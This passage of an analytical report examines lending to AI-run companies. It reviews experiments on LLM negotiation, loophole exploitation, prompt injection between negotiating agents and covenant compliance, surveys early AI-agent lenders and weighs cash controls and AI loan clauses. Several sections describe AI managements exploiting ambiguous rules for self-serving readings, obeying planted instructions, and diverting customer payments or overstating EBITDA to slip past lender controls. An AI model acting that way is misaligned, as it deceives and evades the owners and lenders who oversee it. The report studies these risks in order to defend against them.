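Three or five runs per case would be too few. Sonnet 4.6's rise from 44% to 58% survival could be chance even with 50 runs per case, and detecting a difference of that size four times out of five would take about 200. Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench cost $265 in model usage fees, so two cases of 200 runs would cost about $106,000 at that rate. Running both cases through the same random events would reduce the number of runs needed. Chen and colleagues already do something similar by giving each part of their simulator its own random numbers, so a change in advertising, for example, doesn't alter the order in which market research uncovers new customers.

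A further version could let the agent ask the lender to waive the spending limit. In half the runs the loan would be well covered, and in the rest the lender would be likely to lose money on a bad project. The experiment would measure how often an AI management asks for a waiver and how much of the owners' money it offers for one.

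## Experiments: AI agents bargaining and interpreting rules

An AI management that wants more freedom with cash can bargain for looser covenants, ask for a waiver after a breach, or interpret the contract as permitting what the lenders meant to prevent. Researchers have tested skills similar to each of these, mostly with AI agents that trade goods or follow company rules.

### Bargaining between agents

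Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain with each other 9,840 times. In each negotiation, a buyer and a seller try to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knows how strong demand will be. A borrower resembles the buyer because it usually knows more about its prospects than its lender does.

The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time, but they took about three rounds on average, while rational players would need 1.25. Each round reduced the deal's value, and the delay lost them 21 to 34% of the possible gains. In 19.2% of negotiations with the weakest models, one side accepted a contract that lost it money, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend that companies using weaker models automatically check every deal's profit before signing, and a bank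 could run the same check on waivers.

Among models from the same company, the stronger one took a slightly larger share of the gains. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer took 37.9% of the gains and a GPT-5-mini buyer took 35.2%. Strength was a poor predictor of a model's share when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to its rivals' models, while Google's kept 48%.

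The agents' stated patience mattered much more. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting, and these losses explained 90% of the variation in how the agents split the gains. A company can choose what to tell its agent about patience, regardless of how much it would really lose by waiting. Marlow's owners could instruct their agents to bargain as if a waiver were not urgent, although the lenders would know the date of the next covenant test.

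In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace in December 2025. The company ran four parallel versions of the market, and in two of them it randomly assigned each person an agent running on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 in one version, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

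People with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. A bank could also fail to notice a worse deal, because it sees the terms it agreed to but not those a better negotiator would have got. It could at least compare what its AI-run and human-run borrowers pay for similar waivers.

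Other studies disagree about whether better models bargain better. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models got better prices both as buyers and as sellers, and that the seller's model affected the price more than the buyer's did. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four leading models with human negotiators and reports that newer and better models were no better at negotiating. The models took extreme positions and held them regardless of their bargaining power. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), a study at the software company Salesforce by Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, gave agents information about what the other side valued. The agents used it to describe the other side accurately but didn't reliably get better deals, and the result depended heavily on the opening offers. These deals had several terms, as loans do, so an advantage in haggling over a bicycle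 may not carry over to a credit agreement.

The evidence on instructions is also mixed. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference once Anthropic allowed for those sellers' higher asking prices. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports larger effects from a tournament of more than 180,000 negotiations, in which over 250 people wrote instructions for the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Agents told to be warm reached more deals but claimed less value in each, while agents told to be dominant claimed more. A borrower that has breached a covenant would probably do better with a warm agent, since it needs the waiver more than it needs a low fee.

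Either side could bargain with a purpose-built program instead of a language model. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tested nine language models on freight prices against programs built for negotiation. The models lost clearly to the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none, though all nine models were fairly small. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), from Google DeepMind, compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical agents in trading games. The statistical agents gained the most by making aggressive offers, though the other players rejected many of them. People and language models did about equally well.

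### An AI as the creditor

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models*, tested agents that were trying to recover overdue personal loans. They generated 975 artificial debt records that resembled a financial technology company's real ones and used 390 of them for testing. One agent played the creditor. Another, always the same Qwen model, played a debtor who knew things about their own finances that the creditor did not. They negotiated over four terms:

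- a discount of up to 30% of the debt
- the share to pay immediately, from 5 to 50%
- up to 14 days in which to make that first payment
- three to 24 monthly instalments for the rest

Two finance professionals did the same job as creditors for comparison.

| Creditor | Share of debt recovered | Days until a quarter was repaid | Debtor's financial health afterwards (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
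| Finance professionals | 98.5% | 17 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 27 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 | 93.3% | 35 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.1% | 38 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 88.5% | 37 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 87.2% | 46 | 0.79 |

Every model recovered less than the professionals, and more slowly, although its instructions stressed the cost of concessions. Giving a struggling borrower more time can be a good decision, but most of the models conceded more than the professionals and still left the debtor worse off. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models gave too much weight to harmony and agreement.

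They then added a second agent that judged each proposal before the creditor's agent sent it. The creditor's overall score rose from 0.74 to 0.84, but the debtors' health score fell from 0.77 to 0.65. A bank could put a similar check between its negotiating agent and Marlow's agents. *EQ-Negotiator*, by Liu, Long and Brintrup (2025), proposes instead that a credit agent vary its emotional tone, for example by expressing measured anger at a client who stays hostile.

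These results suggest that a bank's agent might grant waivers for too little in return, but the experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the debts were small. The debtors were also short of money, whereas the borrower that should worry Marlow's owners has plenty of cash and wants permission to spend it.

The loan records show that real borrowers return to the same lenders about the same contract. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition comes closer to this than single bargains do. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026) describes a league in which agents made a series of deals with different opponents, and the value of each deal depended on the others. An agent that expects to meet the same lender again has a reason to protect its reputation, but a series of different opponents doesn't test whether it does.

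### Persuading a reviewer

A bank's reviewing agent has to read what the borrower sends, so a borrower could try to manipulate the agent as well as argue its case. Vaccaro and colleagues found that prompt injection (placing instructions for the other side's agent inside an ordinary message) could be effective in their tournament. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models that bargained on a person's behalf. Depending on the model, they obeyed instructions planted in the other side's message in 5 to 57% of cases, and revealed a private fact or limit in 2 to 56% of cases when the other side invented a reason for asking.

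The best model represented its user faithfully in 75% of scenarios and the weakest in 6%, while a simple program with fixed rules did so in 92% with the same information. Some agents also asked their user to approve an amount that the other side had never offered. One model did this in 27% of scenarios, and the others in at most 7%. If Marlow's directors keep the right to approve waiver fees, they will need to see the lenders' own message as well as the agents' account of it.

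A reviewer might also go easy on a borrower that runs on the same model. In *Project Deal*, one employee told her agent to buy something as a gift for itself. The agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and explained that it was Claude. The seller's agent replied that it loved the idea of the balls going to "a fellow Claude", and the sale went ahead. This is weak evidence about a bank, because a seller of ping-pong balls has little to lose by being generous.

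Liang and Xu's figures are not evidence that copies of a model treat each other equally. When one model played both sides, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. A Qwen seller therefore kept about 30% against a copy of itself, close to the 27% that the strongest Qwen model kept against rivals, so Qwen seems to be a weak seller whoever the buyer is. To detect favouritism, researchers would have to tell some agents that they face a copy and others that they face a stranger, and compare the terms.

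### Rereading the rules

An agent doesn't need anyone's consent to interpret a contract in its own favour. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested whether models do this by giving them a goal and an ambiguous instruction that conflicted with it.

In the simplest test, the agent owned a number of objects, such as gold rings, and was told to keep as many as possible but comply with requests. A user then asked for "some" of them. One ring technically counts as "some", but the user probably wants more. Llama-3.1-70B gave a single item in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000, and the item's value made no difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly. When asked separately, both models always answered that the user wanted more than one, so they hadn't misunderstood the request.

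Another test used rules of the form "A and B or C", which have two meanings depending on how the conditions are grouped. Suppose Marlow's contract lets it buy another company "if its debt is below 3 times EBITDA and the agent bank consents or it has had no default for a year". Marlow has debt of 4 times EBITDA, no consent and no default in the past year. It can buy the company if a year without default is enough by itself, but not if the debt limit applies in every case.

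Choi and colleagues tested models on ambiguous rules in a tax problem and a card game, reversing the payoffs in half the cases. A model that always read the rule the same way would score 50 out of 100, and one that always chose the reading that suited it would score 100 in the game. Larger models mostly scored on the self-serving side of 50, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaned further that way than Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o, but none came close to exploiting every case. When the rule had only one possible meaning, the larger models followed it more than 90% of the time, even when doing so was against their interests. The tax results are harder to interpret because many models believed that the government would prefer people to pay less tax.

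The third test used 36 short stories in which a boss, an equal or a subordinate makes an ambiguous request. People use loopholes differently depending on who is asking, partly because a boss can punish them. The models' use of loopholes did not vary consistently with who was asking. If the same were true of loan covenants, lenders' power to demand repayment would do less to discourage self-serving readings by an AI management than by human managers. But the models in these tests faced no consequences for choosing a loophole and received no feedback.

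The models are also old. Some that Choi and colleagues tested, including small ones trained to reason at length, rarely exploited the ambiguity. The researchers had also given each agent a goal that conflicted with the request. An AI management told to raise sales would face a similar conflict with a spending limit, although its instructions might also tell it to respect the lenders' intentions.

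### Finding the rule that applies

A borrower can break a covenant by mistake if it applies the wrong version of a rule or forgets one while working on something else. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents for this kind of mistake with 50 tasks modelled on the work of a large payments company. The agent has 789 documents, some of them out of date or meant for other products and countries, and can discover 601 tools. It also has to get information and approvals from a simulated customer. A program checks whether the agent achieved the customer's goal and whether it followed the rules at each step.

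| Model | Reached the goal | Broke a rule along the way | Reached the goal and kept the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 4.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64.7% | 5.3% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.7% | 9.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0% | 28.0% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5 attempted each task once, and the other models made three attempts at each. GPT-6 Sol succeeded on all three attempts in only 40% of the tasks.

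The rules resemble covenants in some ways. In one example, an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent that pays a $60 bill from it breaks the rule at once, even though the payment goes through and later refunds restore the balance. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made this kind of mistake in four runs that reached their goal and ended with enough cash. Marlow's lenders test its debt once a quarter, so they would miss a breach that began and ended between test dates unless they also watched the daily figures.

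Finding the right document was only part of the difficulty. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate rose from 43% to 50% when Zhao and colleagues gave it the documents that applied, and to 70% when they instead gave it everything the customer knew at the start. The failures look more like errors than attempts to gain an advantage, and the strongest models rarely broke a rule.

### How far this is from a syndicated loan

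In the loophole tests, a model only has to notice a single vague word to give away one ring instead of several. J. Crew and Serta also needed investors or lenders to join their deals. The tests include no other party who could refuse, no lawyers to warn that a reading is weak and no court that might reject it years later.

The terms of a loan may also be spread over many documents. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026) tested models on real agreements, including a $1.8 billion credit facility for the engineering company Fluor and an amendment to it. According to the paper, one transaction can involve dozens of documents, which together are too long for a model to read at once. An agent may have to find an old amendment before it can say what a covenant now requires.

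Models seem to know what a loan contract usually contains. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid a clause in each of 119 recent contracts and asked six models to pick the missing one. They were right 87% of the time overall and 95% for credit facilities, but only 61% for indemnification clauses, which the parties tend to negotiate individually. The exceptions that borrowers have exploited were often in negotiated clauses, where knowing the standard wording is less useful.

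The bargaining experiments also put less at risk than a loan does. An agent that haggled too hard over a bicycle lost only the sale, and none of the experiments had a lender that could demand early repayment of everything it was owed. A borrower that angers such a lender may lose the company. The experiments therefore can't show whether an AI management would become more cautious as the possible penalty grew.

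### The same skills on the lender's side

Before signing, a lender could ask a model to list every meaning of each clause, and could then rewrite any clause that has more than one. In Choi and colleagues' card game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out both readings of a rule before choosing the one with the higher payoff. Models can also check for known protections. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests, includes one on recognising clauses that block transfers like J. Crew's. Five early models scored between 9% and 87% on it, and current models would probably do better.

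After a loan is signed, the lender has to check the borrower's figures every quarter. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *FormaFin*, tested this on 143 real covenants from loan agreements that US companies filed between 1993 and 2015. They made up 1,064 compliance reports and asked whether the borrower had complied, how far its earnings could fall before a breach, and how much more it could borrow.

Models that only read the covenant and the report did worst on breaches, when a lender most needs them to be right. A model with 70 billion parameters answered 94.6% of questions correctly when earnings could fall 20% before a breach, but 52.2% when the borrower was already 1 to 5% over the limit. It usually noticed the breach but miscalculated its size.

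Hall and Eiers then trained small models to translate each covenant once into a formula. A solver, a program that does exact logic and arithmetic, applies the formula to each new set of figures. If Marlow has debt of $190 million, EBITDA of $36 million and a debt limit of 5 times EBITDA, the correct answers are that it is in breach, that its EBITDA would have to rise by 5.6% to comply, and that it owes $10 million too much. This method got 94.8% of answers right with a model of 7 billion parameters.

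The formulas also caught 95.6% to 99.7% of the mistakes that other models made when they read the covenants directly, but wrongly flagged about 5% of correct answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97% by reading directly, slightly better than the formulas. But Sonnet 5.5 was one of the two models Hall and Eiers used to define the correct answers, which may have helped its score.

The experiment also supports the argument that a bank should not rely on the same model as its borrower. Two translators trained from the same starting model produced matching formulas for 132 of the 143 covenants, but 19 of the matching formulas were wrong in some situations, mostly around the date when a new limit took effect. Translators built from different model families agreed on fewer covenants, about 78%, but at least 99.9% of their answers on those covenants were right. A lender that uses two unrelated models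 would therefore have to send more covenants to a human analyst but could trust the remaining answers more.

A formula cannot detect dishonest figures from the borrower. Hall and Eiers gave the models EBITDA as a single number, so the test did not cover add-backs. If Marlow's agents add back $10 million of savings that will never arrive, the solver will apply the covenant correctly to an overstated EBITDA. Hall and Eiers also kept only covenants that two models had interpreted the same way, which favours simple ones. Accuracy was 96.3% on most of these but 88.8% where the limit changed with dates or conditions.

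Better tools for both sides may still favour the borrower over the life of a loan. A lender that finds a gap in a draft can refuse to lend until the wording changes. Once Marlow has signed, the wording is fixed for six years unless both sides agree to change it, and Marlow's agents can search the contract again with each new model. The lenders can search again too, but they need Marlow's consent to close any gap they find, and they can usually get it only when Marlow wants something from them.

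## Loans to AI agents so far, and the controls lenders place on the money

The first companies to offer credit to AI agents mostly control the borrower's money, so they depend less on how the borrower reads the contract. They lend small sums, hold deposits or take repayment automatically. The little evidence about how well this works consists of one announced loan of unknown size, some credit lines with limits as low as $10, and a few shops that AI agents run with their owners' money. Nearly all of it comes from companies describing their own products.

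### The Bank of Bots loan

Bank of Bots, a US company that offers accounts and credit to AI agents, announced in 2026 what it called the world's first loan issued to and managed by an AI agent. According to FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026), the agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received the money in a digital wallet it controls. The loan was in USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar. The agent's human operator passed the identity checks.

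FF News and The Paypers, a trade publication about payments, both follow the company's announcement closely, so they amount to one source. Neither report gives the loan's size, interest rate, due date or any covenant. Both describe repayment as something the agent will do later, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the agent has repaid.

It is also unclear who has to repay a loan if the agent doesn't. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a lender can't sue it. A court would probably look to the operator for repayment, as the only party known to have passed an identity check. FF News reports that Bank of Bots based its lending decision "partially" on the agent's past transactions. If the rest of the decision depended on the operator, this was close to an ordinary small-business loan, except that the owner's software signed the form.

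The instructions that Bank of Bots gives to agents describe spending limits but no covenants. The operator can cap how much and how often an agent spends, and can freeze its payments. Each agent has a score out of 100, based on proof of past payments, which can change those limits. A $1,000 limit would become $1,500 for an agent that scores 80 or more, and $600 for one below 45. This resembles a covenant that tightens as a borrower's record gets worse, except that the operator, who is on the borrower's side, sets the basic limits and can switch the adjustment off. The limits therefore protect the operator from the agent, but they protect a lender only while the operator leaves them in place.

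The instructions contain no command for taking out or repaying a loan. They also run the bitcoin payments on "regtest", a private test network whose coins are worthless, though this may apply only to the version that developers try out.

### Tiny loans and loans against cash

Floe, another company that lends to AI agents, claims to have issued more than 3,000 credit lines without a default. That record is unsurprising given the terms in Floe's *Agent Operators*. For example, an agent deposits $10,000 of USDC, borrows back $9,500, and recovers its deposit when it repays. The lender holds more than it lent, so it can lose very little, and the agent has less to spend than before. On these terms, the company with the $500 million loan would first have to deposit $526 million, and a company with that much cash could pay it to its shareholders without borrowing.

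Floe plans to lend up to 150% of the deposit to agents with a good repayment record, relying on money that customers owe them. Those loans would be a better test of whether debt limits the cash an agent can keep. But Floe's *Agent Working Capital* also describes a single command that lets an agent repay a loan and immediately borrow again. As long as some lender is willing, the agent pays little more than the interest when a loan comes due.

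Clawloan lends without collateral. According to its *Agent Documentation*, a new agent can borrow $10 to $50 for up to seven days, at 2 to 8% a year. At the highest rate, borrowing $50 for a week costs about 8 cents. After at least five repayments, the limit rises to between $100 and $500. Lenders also receive 5% of the profit an agent makes with the money, but in Clawloan's sample repayment request the agent fills in its own profit. Marlow's lenders have a larger version of this problem, because Marlow's agents calculate the EBITDA that the lenders test.

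Small limits cap the loss on each agent, but an agent that defaults could return under a new name. *Unsecured Lending via Delegated Underwriting* (2026) proposes a scheme in which every new borrower needs a sponsor with a limited capacity to back loans, and the sponsor's side bears the loss if the borrower defaults. Credit grows only when borrowers repay, so inventing new identities creates no new credit. The scheme has to begin with sponsors whom lenders already trust, and it doesn't deal with sponsors who collude.

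ustack's *Agent Credit* describes a simpler arrangement, in which an agent borrows through Aave, a lending program on a blockchain, while its owner controls the collateral and the limit. The owner's property is then at stake, so the owner has a reason to watch the agent.

### Who owes the money when an AI runs a business

The firm behind an AI agent says the agent registered a company in Ohio in May 2026. Registration would make it easier to settle who is liable for any loan, because a company can own property and a lender can sue it. If this company borrowed, it would owe the money, and its human owners would owe nothing unless they had guaranteed the debt.

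Andon Labs, which built Vending-Bench, lets AI agents run real shops. Its San Francisco store, Andon Market, opened in 2026 with an agent called Luna in charge. Luna owes none of the store's fixed charges. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease (Blooloop, *Andon Market*) and formally employs the two full-time staff Luna hired (Fortune, 2026).

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the AI agent Luna had a budget of $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Luna soon made large orders that the shop didn't need, and it forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Willison (2026) writes in *5th May 2026* that another agent, at the company's café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. These purchases look like mistakes rather than empire building, but they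 are real examples of an AI management wasting its owners' cash. Rent and wages did not prevent them, probably because the agents still had plenty left to spend.

Natural, a company that builds payment systems for AI agents, has a $100 million credit facility from the investment firm Upper90. The borrower is Natural, which has human managers, though its announcement describes agents as future users of credit. If its customers' agents fail to pay, Natural still owes Upper90 whatever it has drawn.

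An ordinary bank loan to a small AI-run firm would probably have a human responsible for it too. Wells Fargo requires an individual guarantor, personally liable for the entire debt, on one of its business credit lines. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) reports that Wells Fargo and Citi also make customers responsible for mistakes by an AI agent they have let into their accounts. Ant International, a payments company, instead covers all losses when an agent misreads an instruction or acts on a malicious prompt, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). This protection is for payment errors, so it wouldn't cover a loan that the agent spent badly but as instructed.

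### Collecting the interest without the agents' help

The company with the $500 million loan owes $40 million of interest a year, or $10 million a quarter. Its lenders have several ways to collect the interest even if its management doesn't want to pay.

| Control | How the lender would get the interest | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Account the lender controls | Customers pay into the account, and the lender takes its interest before releasing the rest | The agents tell customers to pay into another account |
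| Automatic sweep | The bank takes a share of each receipt, or of the cash left on a set date | Receipts fall, or the agents spend the cash before the date |
| Spending limit | The limit collects nothing, but it leaves cash in the account for the payment date | The agents buy on credit or split one purchase into several |
| Release by a third party | An independent firm holds the receipts and pays the lender first | The firm relies on documents that the agents prepared |
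| Self-executing code | A program moves $10 million a quarter out of a digital wallet | The wallet is empty or the code contains an error |

USD.AI, which makes loans for buying AI chips, combines two of these controls. According to The Defiant, a separate company set up for the loan owns the chips, the customer contract and the revenue accounts. The customer pays into a controlled account, and the operator of the chips receives money only after the separate company has paid principal and interest. This suits a business with one large customer under contract. It is less suited to a manufacturer with thousands of customers, which can divert payments by opening a new account and putting its number on the next invoice.

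The agents could divert money without the lender noticing, because the interest would still arrive. The controlled account normally has $25 million a year left before the sweep. If customers paid that amount into a second account, the controlled account would still cover all the debt service but would have nothing left to sweep, and the agents would keep $25 million instead of $12.5 million. To catch this, the lender would have to compare the account with the company's sales or tax records.

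A lender that takes a share of each receipt, instead of sweeping cash once a year, gets its money before the agents can spend it. Cash App, a payments app, lets borrowers choose to have the bank withhold 10% of the money coming into their accounts. If the company in the example sold $400 million of goods a year, a 10% share would cover its $40 million of interest. If sales fell to $300 million, the share would bring in only $30 million, leaving the company $10 million short. A share of receipts therefore takes less in bad years, when good projects may need the money. But it depends on sales, so it takes as much from a company that is losing money as from one that has a surplus and the same sales.

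Qupital (2026), a Hong Kong company that lends to online merchants, announced in October 2026 that its programs would automatically intercept a shop's revenue when sales deviated from set levels. This protects the lender but does not help owners who worry about free cash flow, because a shop that meets its targets would keep all its excess cash.

Automatic repayment has a longer record among human-run borrowers. The Paypers' *Visa pairs VisaNet data with onchain lending* (2026) reports that Credit Coop has used code to fund and collect more than $2.5 billion since 2023 with no reported defaults. This total counts money again each time it is repaid and re-lent. The borrowers are also payment-card programmes whose income is visible in Visa's settlement data, so the record doesn't show how well the code would work on a borrower trying to avoid it.

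Spending limits work best when someone other than the agents holds the cash. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that giving agents permission to spend is more important than giving them their own money. The company's treasury keeps the cash and sets the amount, the payee and the purpose. Gearbox's *Bot Execution* describes a similar system for blockchain loans, in which an account's owner permits an agent to perform particular operations and can revoke that permission. If the agents in the example could spend only $30 million on projects, the $45 million for debt service would still be there when payment fell due. The limit has to cover orders as well as payments, because an agent that buys machines on 60 days' credit commits cash before spending it.

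A lender can also use a third party to make sure the loan goes where it should. USD.AI puts the money in escrow with an independent firm, which pays the equipment supplier only after someone has verified that the servers are installed and running. In the $500 million example, an escrow firm could send the whole loan straight to the shareholders. This would satisfy Jensen's condition that the company must not keep the proceeds, even if its agents wanted to keep them.

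*Quantifying Trust* (2026) applies the idea to every large payment an agent wants to make. An underwriter estimates the chance that the job will fail, then sets a premium and an amount of collateral. The collateral rises steeply with risk around a chosen midpoint. If the midpoint is a 10% chance of failure, a $10 million payment at that risk needs $5 million of collateral, and a much safer one needs almost none. If the requester won't pay the premium, the payment goes ahead only if a human overrides the system. Both schemes check that a purchase is genuine, but an unnecessary machine would still pass if it arrived on time and worked.

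### When the loan is a computer program

A loan written as code can be enforced only against assets the program can reach, and it can't seize the factories and unpaid invoices that make up most of the company's assets. Lending programs on blockchains usually address this by requiring digital collateral worth more than the loan. A company that has just given $500 million to its shareholders is unlikely to have enough left to provide that collateral.

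According to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), these programs also depend on correct code, accurate price data from outside, and buyers for the collateral they seize. A wrong price can make a program seize a sound borrower's collateral or fail to act against a failing one. Floe avoids this problem in its main market because the loan and the deposit are in the same token. Its program treats them as equal in value and needs no price data.

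Forced sales can also hurt other borrowers. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026) simulates a market with 15 AI borrowers, five on each of three small language models. The program takes collateral worth 8% more than the debt it is collecting and sells it into a pool that starts with 1,000 tokens and $100,000. The number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars in the pool stays constant, so a sale of 50 tokens would push the price from $100 to about $91 before fees. The lower price could put other borrowers over their limits. Borrowers on the same model may also sell at the same moment, which would make the price fall further.

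A program that always collects loan payments would take them even in a year when the company needed the money for good projects. If the lender can pause the program, the company can ask for relief, but then the agents can bargain over the payments as they could under a paper contract.

### AI clauses in credit agreements

Lawyers have begun to suggest clauses about AI for ordinary loans. National Law Review's *Lenders Beware* (2026), an article from the law firm Goulston & Storrs, is written for lenders to companies that develop or depend on AI. Its suggestions include:

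- a promise to comply with AI regulation, as part of the usual promise to obey the law
- statements that the borrower obtained its training data legally, may use its customers' data to train its systems, and knows of no misuse of its models
- reports to the lender about regulators' inquiries, serious model failures, data incidents and lawsuits
- covenants to maintain internal controls and policies for managing the risks of AI

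The article predicts no uniform market standard soon. Its clauses treat AI as a product or a tool, and none covers a change of the model that runs the firm. The closest clause is the duty to report model failures, but owners who replace a working model with a newer one have no failure to report. Loan contracts commonly treat a change of control as a default, but that usually means a change in who owns the shares. Marlow could therefore replace its whole management without breaching either kind of clause.

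A clause that covers this might read: "The Borrower shall not replace the AI system that makes its investment, borrowing or payout decisions, or change that system's instructions on those matters, without the consent of the Required Lenders." It has to mention instructions because the same model can handle cash very differently when its instructions change. It would also need a list of replacements the lenders accept in advance, since the model's supplier may retire it and put Marlow in breach through no decision of Marlow's own.

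The clause could also hurt the owners, who would need the lenders' permission to remove Marlow's agents even if the agents were wasting cash. Lenders who felt safe might charge for that permission or prefer the management they already knew. The loan could instead require that the lenders be given notice and allowed to test the new system. They would then know what had changed, and the old agents would not be protected.
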